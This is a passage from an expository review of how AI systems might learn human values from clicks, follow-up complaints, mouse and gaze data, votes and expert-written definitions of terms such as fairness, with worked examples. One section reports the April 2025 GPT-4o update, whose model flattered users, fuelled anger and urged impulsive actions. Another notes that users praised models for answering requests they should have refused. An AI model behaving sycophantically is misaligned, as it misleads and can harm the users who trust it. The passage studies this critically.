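The kind of engagement mattered too. Reposts matched people's stated values fairly well (0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans), as did likes (0.25 and 0.22). Replies hardly matched them (−0.07 and 0.06), presumably because people often reply to argue. X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so users who argue with posts they dislike may be training the algorithm to show them more of those posts. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their data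 on personal engagement came from only 149 participants, and replies are rare.

This makes the 93% that the earlier model assigned to replies look doubtful, at least as a rule for other parts of the platform. A reply shows that someone found a post important enough to answer, but not whether they endorsed it. The text of the reply would be much better evidence of that.

### Complaints and praise in conversations with AI

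Chatbots have an advantage here because their users often say what was wrong with an answer. Rating buttons collect less feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier research in which frequent requests for ratings made users less satisfied.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat users shared their logs in exchange for access to GPT models, which they used for everyday tasks. LMSYS users mostly wanted to test and compare models. The researchers distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information.

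Researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, little of it positive. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations automatically, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may well do better, but even the human labellers sometimes disagreed.

Rewarding a model for responses that users praise is risky. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers noticed that users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request it should have refused, and some were encouraging it to go further. A system that repeats whatever earned praise would also learn from these users.

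Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write new answers to requests from the logs, and trained smaller models on the results. Each training set drew on 20,000 conversations, which were either random or ones in which the original answer had led to a complaint. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini also saw the complaint. These are the scores for one small model, Vicuna-7B, with requests from WildChat:

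| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 short, two-part questions, while WildBench has longer, more complex questions from real users. Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench. A second small model, Mistral-7B, did far worse on WildBench with the complaints (31.8) than with random requests (56.2). One possible reason is that the training taught models to guess at unspoken wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already clear. Simply promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

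GPT-4 graded both tests, so the results don't show whether the people who complained would have preferred the new models. The method also pools everyone's complaints. If one person wants shorter answers and another wants more detail, a single model can't learn a general lesson from both. A follow-up message is good evidence of what one person wanted changed in one answer, and may include the reason, but it is much weaker evidence of what that person cares about in general.

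### Mouse movements and gaze

Most people who read an answer give no feedback in words, but they still scroll through it. Chang and colleagues tested whether such traces reveal which answers people prefer. They paid online workers to ask language models about topics of their choice, and recorded their mouse position and, through a webcam, their gaze about ten times a second. After removing unreliable participants, they had data from 59 people and 1,336 questions. In about half of the tasks, participants saw two answers side by side and said which was better.

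Models that read only the text of the question and answers correctly predicted people's choices about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight language models with direct preference optimisation, a technique that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The improvement in answer quality nearly tripled, from 0.12 to 0.35.

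Mouse data was more useful than webcam data, mainly for long answers, because people have to scroll to read them. Websites can also record mouse movements without special equipment. But these workers knew they would have to judge the answers and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. Someone at home might linger over a paragraph because it is interesting or confusing, or because they were interrupted. Reading behaviour can suggest which of two answers held someone's attention, but not why, and even at 64% accuracy the prediction is wrong about one time in three.

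### Learning one person's corrections

In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) try to infer lasting preferences from follow-up messages. Someone might never say that they like to see every step of a calculation, but repeatedly ask for the missing steps. A single request could be specific to the task, but similar requests across many topics probably reflect a preference.

The method rests on an explicit assumption. If R is the user's satisfaction with an answer, which nobody can observe directly, then

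average of [R(answer after the intervention) − R(answer before it)] > 0

Individual interventions can fail because the model misunderstands the request or the user changes their mind. The assumption is only that, on average, people who ask for changes end up happier with the result.

While a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. UPSHIFT calculates how these numbers differ between the first answer in a conversation and an answer after feedback, then averages the differences over all of a user's conversations. Changes specific to one topic, such as mortgages or holiday plans, should largely cancel out, while a recurring change, such as more steps in the reasoning, should remain. When the user asks something new, the system adds this average to the model's internal numbers, which pushes the answer in the same direction. The model itself stays the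 same and doesn't need to reread old conversations.

Wang and colleagues tested this on new topics with two models. The best settings raised the models' Elo ratings, a score based on pairwise comparisons, from 1364 to 1605 and from 1342 to 1592. On the usual Elo scale, such a difference means winning about 80% of comparisons. However, a language model simulated the 40 users from public LinkedIn profiles, and another judged which answers they would prefer. The experiment shows that the method can pick up consistent preferences when they exist, but provides little evidence about whether real people's interventions make them more satisfied.

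Even if they do, a person can be satisfied without living by their values. Someone who values honesty may keep asking for more encouraging feedback on a weak business plan and be happier with each version, even though each is less honest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

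The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the problem, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

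The problem got through several checks. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over their judgement.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the problem. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. The expert testers were useful because they compared the model's behavior with how it ought to behave, and didn't only consider whether they enjoyed talking to it.

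By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase, and committed to withholding models that behave badly, even when user trials look good.

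A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer when they read it. Long-term satisfaction, such as whether they are still glad of the advice a month later, is harder to measure because the evidence arrives so late.

### The people who read the conversations

AI companies can correct for users' weakness for flattery by paying other people to judge the answers. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rating the replies. Leaked documents showed that the work was partly meant to make the chatbot less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

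This review reduces users' privacy, because contractors can see whole conversations and people use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the conversations told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them.

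*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that European law requires the company that collects the data to inform users, citing a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court. In November, WKNO covered the issue on the radio in *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026).

Privacy is especially hard to protect when the aim is to learn about individuals. *Values in the Wild* could discard any value that appeared in only a few conversations, because it studied users as a group. A system like UPSHIFT has to learn what distinguishes one person from another. It can store a list of numbers instead of the conversations, but computing those numbers still requires processing the conversations. Webcams and mouse tracking raise a greater privacy concern, because people have less control over where they look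 than over what they type.

### Why behaviour may still be the better evidence

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Statements may not predict behaviour, and people in a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. Behavioural data also reflects changes in people over time and covers almost everyone who uses a service, whereas a questionnaire covers only those who agree to answer.

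The Twitter audit provides some support for this view. Milli, Carroll and colleagues built an alternative feed from the tweets that each participant said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common in both feeds. Asking people what they want can therefore make their feed more pleasant but narrower. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, though, so a larger selection might have included civil posts from the other side.

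Some behaviour is also quite deliberate. In the study of X, the accounts people followed and the posts they shared matched their stated values far better than their replies did. The case for using behavioural data is strongest for deliberate actions like these and for matters of taste, where the reason someone prefers one song to another hardly matters. Systems that reward whatever provokes a quick reaction have the weakest case for using it.

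Platforms can use survey answers and clicks together. Milli, Carroll and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many companies already train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions to rank posts, and that this can improve user retention. A fairly small number of answers can thus help to interpret a very large number of clicks. When the two conflict, as they did for political tweets, it makes more sense to ask further questions than to rely on the larger dataset.

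But the questions in such surveys are usually about a whole post. Someone who doesn't want to see more tweets like a tweet they were shown may have found it unfair, dishonest or just boring.

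## Why fitting people's choices does not settle what a value term means

More data works well for predicting people's choices. Given enough tweets, a system will see some that are unfair but interesting and others that are fair but dull, so it can learn whether unfairness or dullness puts people off. But it can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about what people mean by "fair", even if they tell it directly which options they find fairer.

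### One record of choices, two meanings of fairness

Suppose the nurses on a hospital ward vote on weekly rotas. They care about fairness, by which they mean that everyone works a similar number of nights, and about comfort, by which they mean hours that leave enough time to sleep. If each rota has a score for both, their overall score might be:

u = 0.6 × fairness + 0.4 × comfort

A program that learns from their votes could arrive at a different notion of fairness. Call it fairness′, and let it be the sum of the nurses' fairness and comfort scores. The nurses' own fairness score is then fairness′ − comfort, and putting this into the formula gives:

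u = 0.6 × (fairness′ − comfort) + 0.4 × comfort = 0.6 × fairness′ − 0.2 × comfort

Here are three rotas with both versions of fairness:

| Rota | Fairness | Comfort | Fairness′ | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.8 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.4 |

Both formulas give each rota the same overall score, so they predict the same votes. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, C has a 55% chance of beating A and a 65% chance of beating B with either formula. But the second formula implies that the nurses dislike comfort and that rotas A and B are equally fair, although A shares out the nights much more evenly. No number of further votes would reveal the mistake, because both formulas give every possible rota the same score.

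The same thing can happen with any number of values. Write g for the list of scores that the grounding function returns for an option, and w for the list of value weights, so that u = w · g. Now mix the scores with any invertible matrix M, which is a recipe for combining them that one can also reverse. If the weights change to match, the overall score stays the same:

g′ = M g and w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀ w, so w′ · g′ = w · (M⁻¹ M g) = w · g

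The weights can therefore undo any invertible change in the groundings. Measuring the traveller's time in different units was one such change, and it affected only the size of a weight. Mixing two scores can also change a weight's sign.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a related result for a model in which choices also depend on how strongly the separate objectives conflict over the options. Choices therefore give a learner more information, but comparisons still determine only the overall score of each option and "cannot identify individual objectives". With two objectives, a learner can recover them apart from the scale of the conflict between them, but can't tell which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the same comparisons.

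A designer could rule out negative weights, on the grounds that nobody objects to comfort as such. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, require all weights to be positive and to add up to 1. This excludes the −0.2 but not milder mixtures. If fairness″ is 0.8 × fairness + 0.2 × comfort, then

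u = 0.75 × fairness″ + 0.25 × comfort

predicts the same votes and satisfies both requirements. Fairness now seems to matter three times as much as comfort, when to the nurses it matters only one and a half times as much. Data from people with very different priorities would help. For a nurse who cares about nothing but fairness, this mixture would need a negative weight on comfort, so the requirement would exclude it. But a designer can't count on having such people in the data.

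Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't rely on these restrictions to give values their meaning, since they also ask people about each value separately. Their results show how little the overall fit can reveal. In one experiment, a simulated car has to reach its destination while looking after safety and comfort. They compared their method with an earlier one that learns from overall preferences under various weights. These are the shares of new comparisons on which each method agreed with the simulated users:

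| | Overall preferences | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from overall preferences | 89.0% | 75.0% | 64.9% |
| Also asking about each value | 90.8% | 88.3% | 74.8% |

The two methods look about equally good if you read only the first column. The mixing of values may not explain the whole difference, though, because the users were simulated and comfort was evidently hard to learn even with direct questions.

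### When two meanings of fairness go together

Asking "which is fairer?" instead of "which do you prefer?" should keep comfort out of the fairness score, if people answer the question asked. But if two things people might mean by fairness always occur together, the answers can't show which one they mean.

The two uHelp communities disagreed about such a pair. The single parents cared about r, how well members balance the help they request with the help they give. The community for older people cared about e, how evenly the work is spread among those who help. In a group where everyone asks for help about equally often, r and e rise and fall together, because if members return the help they get, they all do a similar amount of work.

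Suppose members compare a good month, with (r, e) = (2, 2), and a bad one, with (0, 0). Whether fairness means r or e, the good month's score is 2 points higher, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. The two meanings only come apart when one feature is high and the other is low:

| Comparison | If fairness means r | If fairness means e |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) against (0, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
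| (2, 0) against (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

An equal mixture of r and e would also give 0.88 in the first row, but 0.50 in the second. If the program has learned only from comparisons like the first, its output for the second depends on which meaning it happened to learn. It may have to handle comparisons like the second as soon as older people join who need a lot of help and can't offer any.

Two features rarely match perfectly, but a near match causes almost the same problem. If the good month has r = 2 and e = 1.9, the probabilities under the two meanings are 88.1% and 87.0%, and it would take roughly 3,500 answers to tell the meanings apart with the usual statistical confidence. A handful of answers about (2, 0) and (0, 2) would be enough. Varied examples can separate two meanings of fairness if people judge fairness itself, but they can't separate the nurses' fairness from fairness′ if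 the nurses only say which rota they prefer.

### What language models conclude from ambiguous choices

When two explanations fit a person's choices equally well, a learner's conclusion depends on its own leanings. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures these leanings in language models. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take the time to explain treatment options, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values having a say in treatment, or that the patient likes family doctors.

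The researchers call their design "confound-then-deconfound". They first show a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, in which a value and a superficial feature always go together. For instance, the user might always prefer AI tools that avoid harm and adapt to their users over tools that correct past errors and never adapt. The model then predicts whether this user would choose a tool that avoids harm but doesn't adapt, or one that corrects errors and does adapt. The share of predictions that follow the value is the model's deep value generalisation rate. A model that favoured neither the value nor the feature would score 0.5.

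The values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five of Schwartz's values. GPT-4o generated candidates for the superficial features, and the researchers kept 20 that crowd workers considered shallow, widely applicable and equally good in either form. The choices concerned AI tools in eight areas, including healthcare, finance and law.

Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the average rate was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. With the standard prompt, rates ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Showing a model 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, as expected, since more examples in which the value and the feature coincide add no information about which one matters.

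Models followed tradition about half the time (0.51), universalism less often (0.42), and the other values even less. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, possibly because the superficial features kept coming up in their reasoning.

A user who simply likes adaptive tools would have made the same choices, so the test had no correct answer, and a rate of 0.30 doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable, and they describe the perfect overlap as a worst case. Their stronger evidence comes from another version of the test, in which they told the models to go by the deeper value. This removed the ambiguity about what to look for, but the rate rose only to 0.33. When the researchers named the values behind the options, models matched them accurately, so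 the models seem to have trouble inferring which value explains a pattern of choices.

The study has no human score for comparison, because the people who checked the materials knew the values in advance. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may have different tendencies. But the ambiguity comes from the examples, so it would remain even with better models.

A more recent experiment changed a model's leaning on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on identical chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. After the chat training, the first copy preferred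 cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The cheese preferences fitted both values, and what each copy learned depended on the explanation that came with them. The models were acquiring their own preferences rather than inferring a user's, but the ambiguity is the same. It is less clear how long the effect of such explanations lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a related technique tended to disappear after further training in reasoning.

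### When people see a situation differently

A learner can also infer the wrong values if it assumes that people understand a situation as it does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes the person knows might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

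In a more elaborate example, Alice wants a coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach through some unlocked buildings, but she thinks the buildings are locked and goes to the restaurant. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes for granted that she knows the map. Rane and colleagues infer her reward function, R, and her understanding of the map, T, together:

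P(R, T | path) ∝ P(path | R, T) × P(R, T)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. For example, suppose Alice goes to the bakery once, when it is easy to reach, and to the restaurant twice, when the bakery is behind the buildings. She goes to her favourite 90% of the time if she thinks she can reach both. If she thinks she can reach only one, she always goes there.

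| Alice's favourite | Knows the shortcuts? | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A learner that assumes she knows the shortcuts considers only the two "yes" rows. It puts the probability that the bakery is her favourite at 0.009/0.09, or 10%. A learner that starts with all four rows equally likely puts it at 0.909/1.09, or about 83%.

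Rane and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on three small grid maps with simulated walkers. The two methods did equally well when a walker knew the shortcuts. The difficult case was a walker who didn't notice the shortcuts and preferred a goal that couldn't be reached without them on two of the three maps. The joint method identified this preference correctly, while the ordinary method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence.

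The researchers also showed the walks to 100 people and asked them which goal each walker preferred. In the difficult case 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint method (0.970) than with the ordinary one (0.757), but these correlations are based on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the shortcuts, so they didn't have to think of this explanation themselves.

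Something similar could happen on uHelp. Members who think volunteers should share the work evenly can't act on this if the app doesn't show how much each volunteer has done, so their choices would make them look indifferent to how the work is shared. A joint method could account for their missing information if a designer had thought of this possibility.

How likely the designer considers each possibility also matters. If the learner in the Alice example starts out 95% sure that she knows the shortcuts, it assigns the bakery a probability of only about 40%. Rane and colleagues dealt with only one feature that people could overlook, and they knew which one it was. They say that such a simple model would clearly be insufficient in real settings, which have countless features. Listing everything people might have in mind when they call something fair would be at least as hard as listing those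 features.

### Is a correct overall score enough?

One could object that it doesn't matter what the program counts as fairness as long as it makes good decisions, and both formulas for the rotas put C first, as the nurses do. Researchers have often used this standard. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited data from it would be enough to infer a reward function that is "behaviorally equivalent" to the true one. The two rota formulas are equivalent in this sense.

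The objection is sound for a system that only has to pick from familiar kinds of options, such as a music service. Problems arise when people use value terms to give the system instructions. Suppose the nurses decide that fairness should count double. Under their meaning of fairness, the formula becomes 1.2 × fairness + 0.4 × comfort. Rota A then scores 4.0 and C scores 3.6, so the ward should switch to A. The program, which predicted every vote correctly, instead calculates 1.2 × fairness′ − 0.2 × comfort. This gives A 4.6 and C 5.4, so it wrongly stays with C.

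Explanations have the same problem. The program could truthfully report that it chose C because C has the highest fairness score, and the nurses would take this to mean that C shares out the nights most evenly. Osman defines value-aware AI as AI that understands people's value systems, abides by them and explains behaviour in terms of them, but notes that research on such explanations remains underdeveloped. A program could avoid value terms and just say how many nights each nurse works. That would often be a better explanation, because the nurses could judge for themselves whether the rota is fair. But it only works when the decisions are simple and few enough for people to check.

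A misunderstanding could harm the nurses in a negotiation. Suppose they say they would accept a less comfortable rota as long as it is just as fair. One point less comfort with the same fairness makes a rota 0.4 points worse by their own formula, but one point less comfort with the same fairness′ makes it 0.2 points better by the program's formula. A program negotiating for them could therefore give up comfort and count it as a gain. Osman and others are working on automated negotiators that consider values such as fairness as well as each side's interests, and these programs would need to identify what the other side means by "fairness".

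New situations are another reason to keep values separate. McKinlay and colleagues point out that context can change between decisions, and that this can change how people interpret values. Suppose a nurse who can't work nights for medical reasons joins the ward. Her colleagues might agree that a fair rota now means an even split of nights among everyone else. If the program has a separate score for fairness, a designer can change that score and keep the weights. If it has only an overall score, it has to learn from new votes. That may be fine for a website with millions of clicks a day, but a ward that votes once a week would have bad rotas for quite some time.

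### Inferring values from other values

Some situations are so new that nobody has made choices about them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes inferring what people would want in such cases from what else they value. For example, he is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never seen the cousin react to a scorpion, but most people value their health, and scorpions threaten it.

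The proposal treats many values as means to other ends. The value of an outcome o is whatever it is worth in itself, r(o), plus its effects on other outcomes that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Each impact is how much the person believes o would change expected value. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would lower her risk from 10% to 4%. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, the vaccination is worth 0.04 × (−100) − 0.10 × (−100) = 6 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

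If Miriam then learned that the vaccine doesn't protect against this year's strain, a system that had stored only the two numbers, 6 for the vaccination and −100 for the flu, would still infer that she wants the vaccination. A system that had also recorded why she wanted it would infer that it no longer has value to her.

Reasons could also help separate meanings that coincide in the data. Suppose uHelp volunteers say that an uneven workload is unfair because someone might get exhausted and leave. This reason points to e rather than r, even if the two have always coincided. The system could then predict that the volunteers would object to a month in which one of them is overloaded, before any such month has occurred.

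The proposal is theoretical, however, and the paper doesn't test it on people. It also requires knowing what people believe, which may not be clear from their behaviour alone. And some people care about fairness for its own sake, not as a means to something else, so their other values may not reveal what they count as fair.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when someone's values depend on a false belief. For example, a smoker might want to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless. The AI could help him get what he wants now, or what he would want if he knew the risks.

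### How much research deals with meaning

Researchers who work on the meaning of value terms often say that their field neglects it. The largest body of evidence for this comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026). They annotated 94 papers on making AI follow human values and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, and 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for them. In 87%, the method involves some form of utility maximisation, or looking for whatever gets the highest overall score. And 91% don't refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

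These percentages apply to one branch of the field. Smart and colleagues started from four highly cited papers, mostly about training models on human preferences or feedback, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and kept 94 that deal with values in some depth. This selection was bound to include many papers on learning from preferences. The researchers don't find the 87% surprising, because maximising a score is built into the method that most of these papers use.

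Some of the annotations were also uncertain. Two people annotated each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defines or describes value. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.22 for this question. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is much more common than the others, and a version that adjusts for this gives 0.50. Annotators agreed more often on whether a paper bases values on preferences or on principles, about 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. It therefore seems safe to say that most of these papers don't define values, but the exact figure of 79% could easily have been different.

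Smart and colleagues also didn't record how many papers try to learn what a value term means to the people who use it, which is the question that matters here. A paper can define "value" carefully without saying what counts as fair, while one that gives an exact formula for fairness but doesn't define "value" would count towards the 79%.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do address that question. They use "value learning" narrowly, to mean working out from people's interactions or examples how well a decision satisfies a value. They write that implementations "remain scarce" and list only a few exceptions, one of which learns ethical principles from examples. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), describes the grounding of value meanings in specific domains as "often overlooked". These are the opinions of people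 who know the literature well, but they didn't count papers systematically, and researchers who develop such methods have a reason to stress how rare the methods are.

Researchers have proposed many definitions for value terms, as the many measures of income inequality show. A designer can pick any of these and give the program a precise rule. Researchers have done much less work to find out which rule a particular group of people would accept as what they mean by the term.

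## Writing down a term's meaning with the people who use it

Designers can also ask people what they mean by a word and store the answer in a form that software can apply. This takes people a lot of time, but it doesn't require a record of thousands of choices, and it produces a definition that anyone can read and dispute.

### A taxonomy for fairness

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a taxonomy that starts with a general concept and ends in conditions that software can check automatically. The taxonomy is a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that lead from broader concepts to narrower ones and never form a loop. Label nodes contain words, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Property nodes contain the checkable conditions and always come at the end of a branch. A node can have several parents, so "equal treatment"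 can belong to both "equality" and "social justice".

Each node can also have an importance score. In the uHelp example, these scores run from −1, for something people oppose, to 1, for something of the greatest importance. Here is a small taxonomy for a community that cares about both of the app's meanings of fairness:

- fairness: 0.75
  - reciprocity: 1
    - members ask for help no more often than they offer it: 1
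  - fair treatment: 0.5
    - volunteers do similar numbers of tasks: 0.5

People only have to score the two properties. The other scores follow from the rule that a parent's importance is the average of its children's, so fairness gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The rule also works downwards, so if people rate fairness at 0.75 and reciprocity at 1, fair treatment must be 0.5. If they rate all three inconsistently, the program reports an error. Because it is an average, a parent's importance can't fall outside the range of its children's.

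The community that supports older people can use the same taxonomy but give the first property an importance of 0 and the second 0.9. In this model, importance is therefore a value weight at the top of the taxonomy, but further down it helps determine what fairness means.

To score a community's behaviour, a program works out how far the community satisfies each property and multiplies each result by the property's importance. It then adds these up and divides by the number of properties. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, a community has rules that spread the tasks evenly, but its incentives to volunteer have had only moderate success. It satisfies the workload property to a degree of 0.9 and the reciprocity property to a degree of 0.5, so its score is

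(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

This number is hard to interpret, because even if the community fully satisfied both properties, it would score only 0.75. If it added a third property with an importance of 0.1 and satisfied it completely, its current score would drop to 0.35, although nothing would have become less fair. Dividing by the total importance would avoid this drop, giving 0.63 before the change and 0.66 after. Osman and d'Inverno present their formula as one simple option and leave the choice to whoever builds the system.

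It matters more what counts as "similar numbers of tasks". Recall the month in which one volunteer handled ten of the twelve requests and two others handled one each. For an even split, six of the twelve tasks would have had to go to someone else, a share of 0.5. The program compares this share with a tolerance, ε:

- Below the tolerance, satisfaction is 1 − share/ε, which is positive.
- Above it, satisfaction is negative and falls to −1 in the worst case, when one volunteer does everything.

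With ε = 0.2, the month gets −0.64, and with ε = 0.6 it gets 0.17. So whether the program classifies the month as unfair depends on a number the members may never have discussed.

Osman and d'Inverno expect the people concerned to agree on the concepts, and they expect engineers to write the properties. Mistakes can easily occur when the properties are written. Osman and d'Inverno describe reciprocity as not asking for more help than one offers, but their formula for it is requests/offers > 1, which only members who ask for more than they offer would satisfy. (The taxonomy above follows their description.) An engineer could fix this in seconds, but most users would never look at the formula. Showing users how the program scores a few familiar cases would help.

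### Three doctors and four principles

Many doctors learn the same four principles, set out by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: autonomy, beneficence (doing good for the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024) set out to define these principles for the Hospital del Mar. They want to build software that shows doctors which principles a treatment would promote or demote, partly to help them decide when to depart from a protocol.

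The team began by collecting cases. In one, the patient was 73, very frail and without social support, and had less than six months to live. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to improve comfort, although the procedure was recorded as not useful. The doctors who documented the case judged that the procedure promoted autonomy and beneficence but demoted non-maleficence and justice.

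Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, describe what came of several months of intensive discussions with three of the hospital's doctors. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the group drew up a list of patient criteria, including expected survival, frailty, independence in daily life and discomfort. The simplest formula the team suggests adds up the changes:

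alignment = sum of (criterion before − criterion after)

This assumes that lower numbers are better. Suppose we number the levels of discomfort and frailty from 1 to 3, and a treatment reduces discomfort from 3 to 1 but raises frailty from 2 to 3. The total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the treatment promotes beneficence. But this treats one step of frailty as exactly as bad as one step of discomfort, which is itself an ethical judgement. The team says the discussions produced "clear equations" for these two principles, but it left the choice of functions in them to a later study.

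The criteria also favour one side in a debate about what beneficence is. *Beneficence, Interests, and Wellbeing in Medicine* (2020) calls the concept ambiguous because a benefit could be either what serves the patient's own goals and wishes or what is better by objective criteria. If a patient would rather go home than live a month longer in hospital, going home is a benefit in the first sense, but perhaps not in the second. Most of the criteria on the list fit the second sense.

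The discussions produced three norms for autonomy. Doctors must tell patients what will happen with and without a treatment, unless they prefer not to know. Doctors must also respect patients' wishes, and nobody may coerce or persuade a patient to accept or refuse. The team turned these into three yes-or-no variables: whether the patient understands the instructions, has heard about each possible treatment and its consequences, and has decided without pressure. None of these variables records whether the doctors did what the patient wanted. A formula with only these variables could give the highest score to doctors who carefully inform a patient but operate after she refuses.

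The group found no norms for justice, although doctors at this hospital had ranked it first among the principles. The team explains that nobody can assess justice from one patient's record, because it depends partly on how the hospital has treated similar patients.

Other researchers' written definitions of justice differ. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) divides justice into need, equity, equality and maximum overall benefit, which can favour different patients. *MedConstBench* (2026), a test for language models, checks whether an answer addresses fair distribution, takes account of vulnerable groups and avoids bias.

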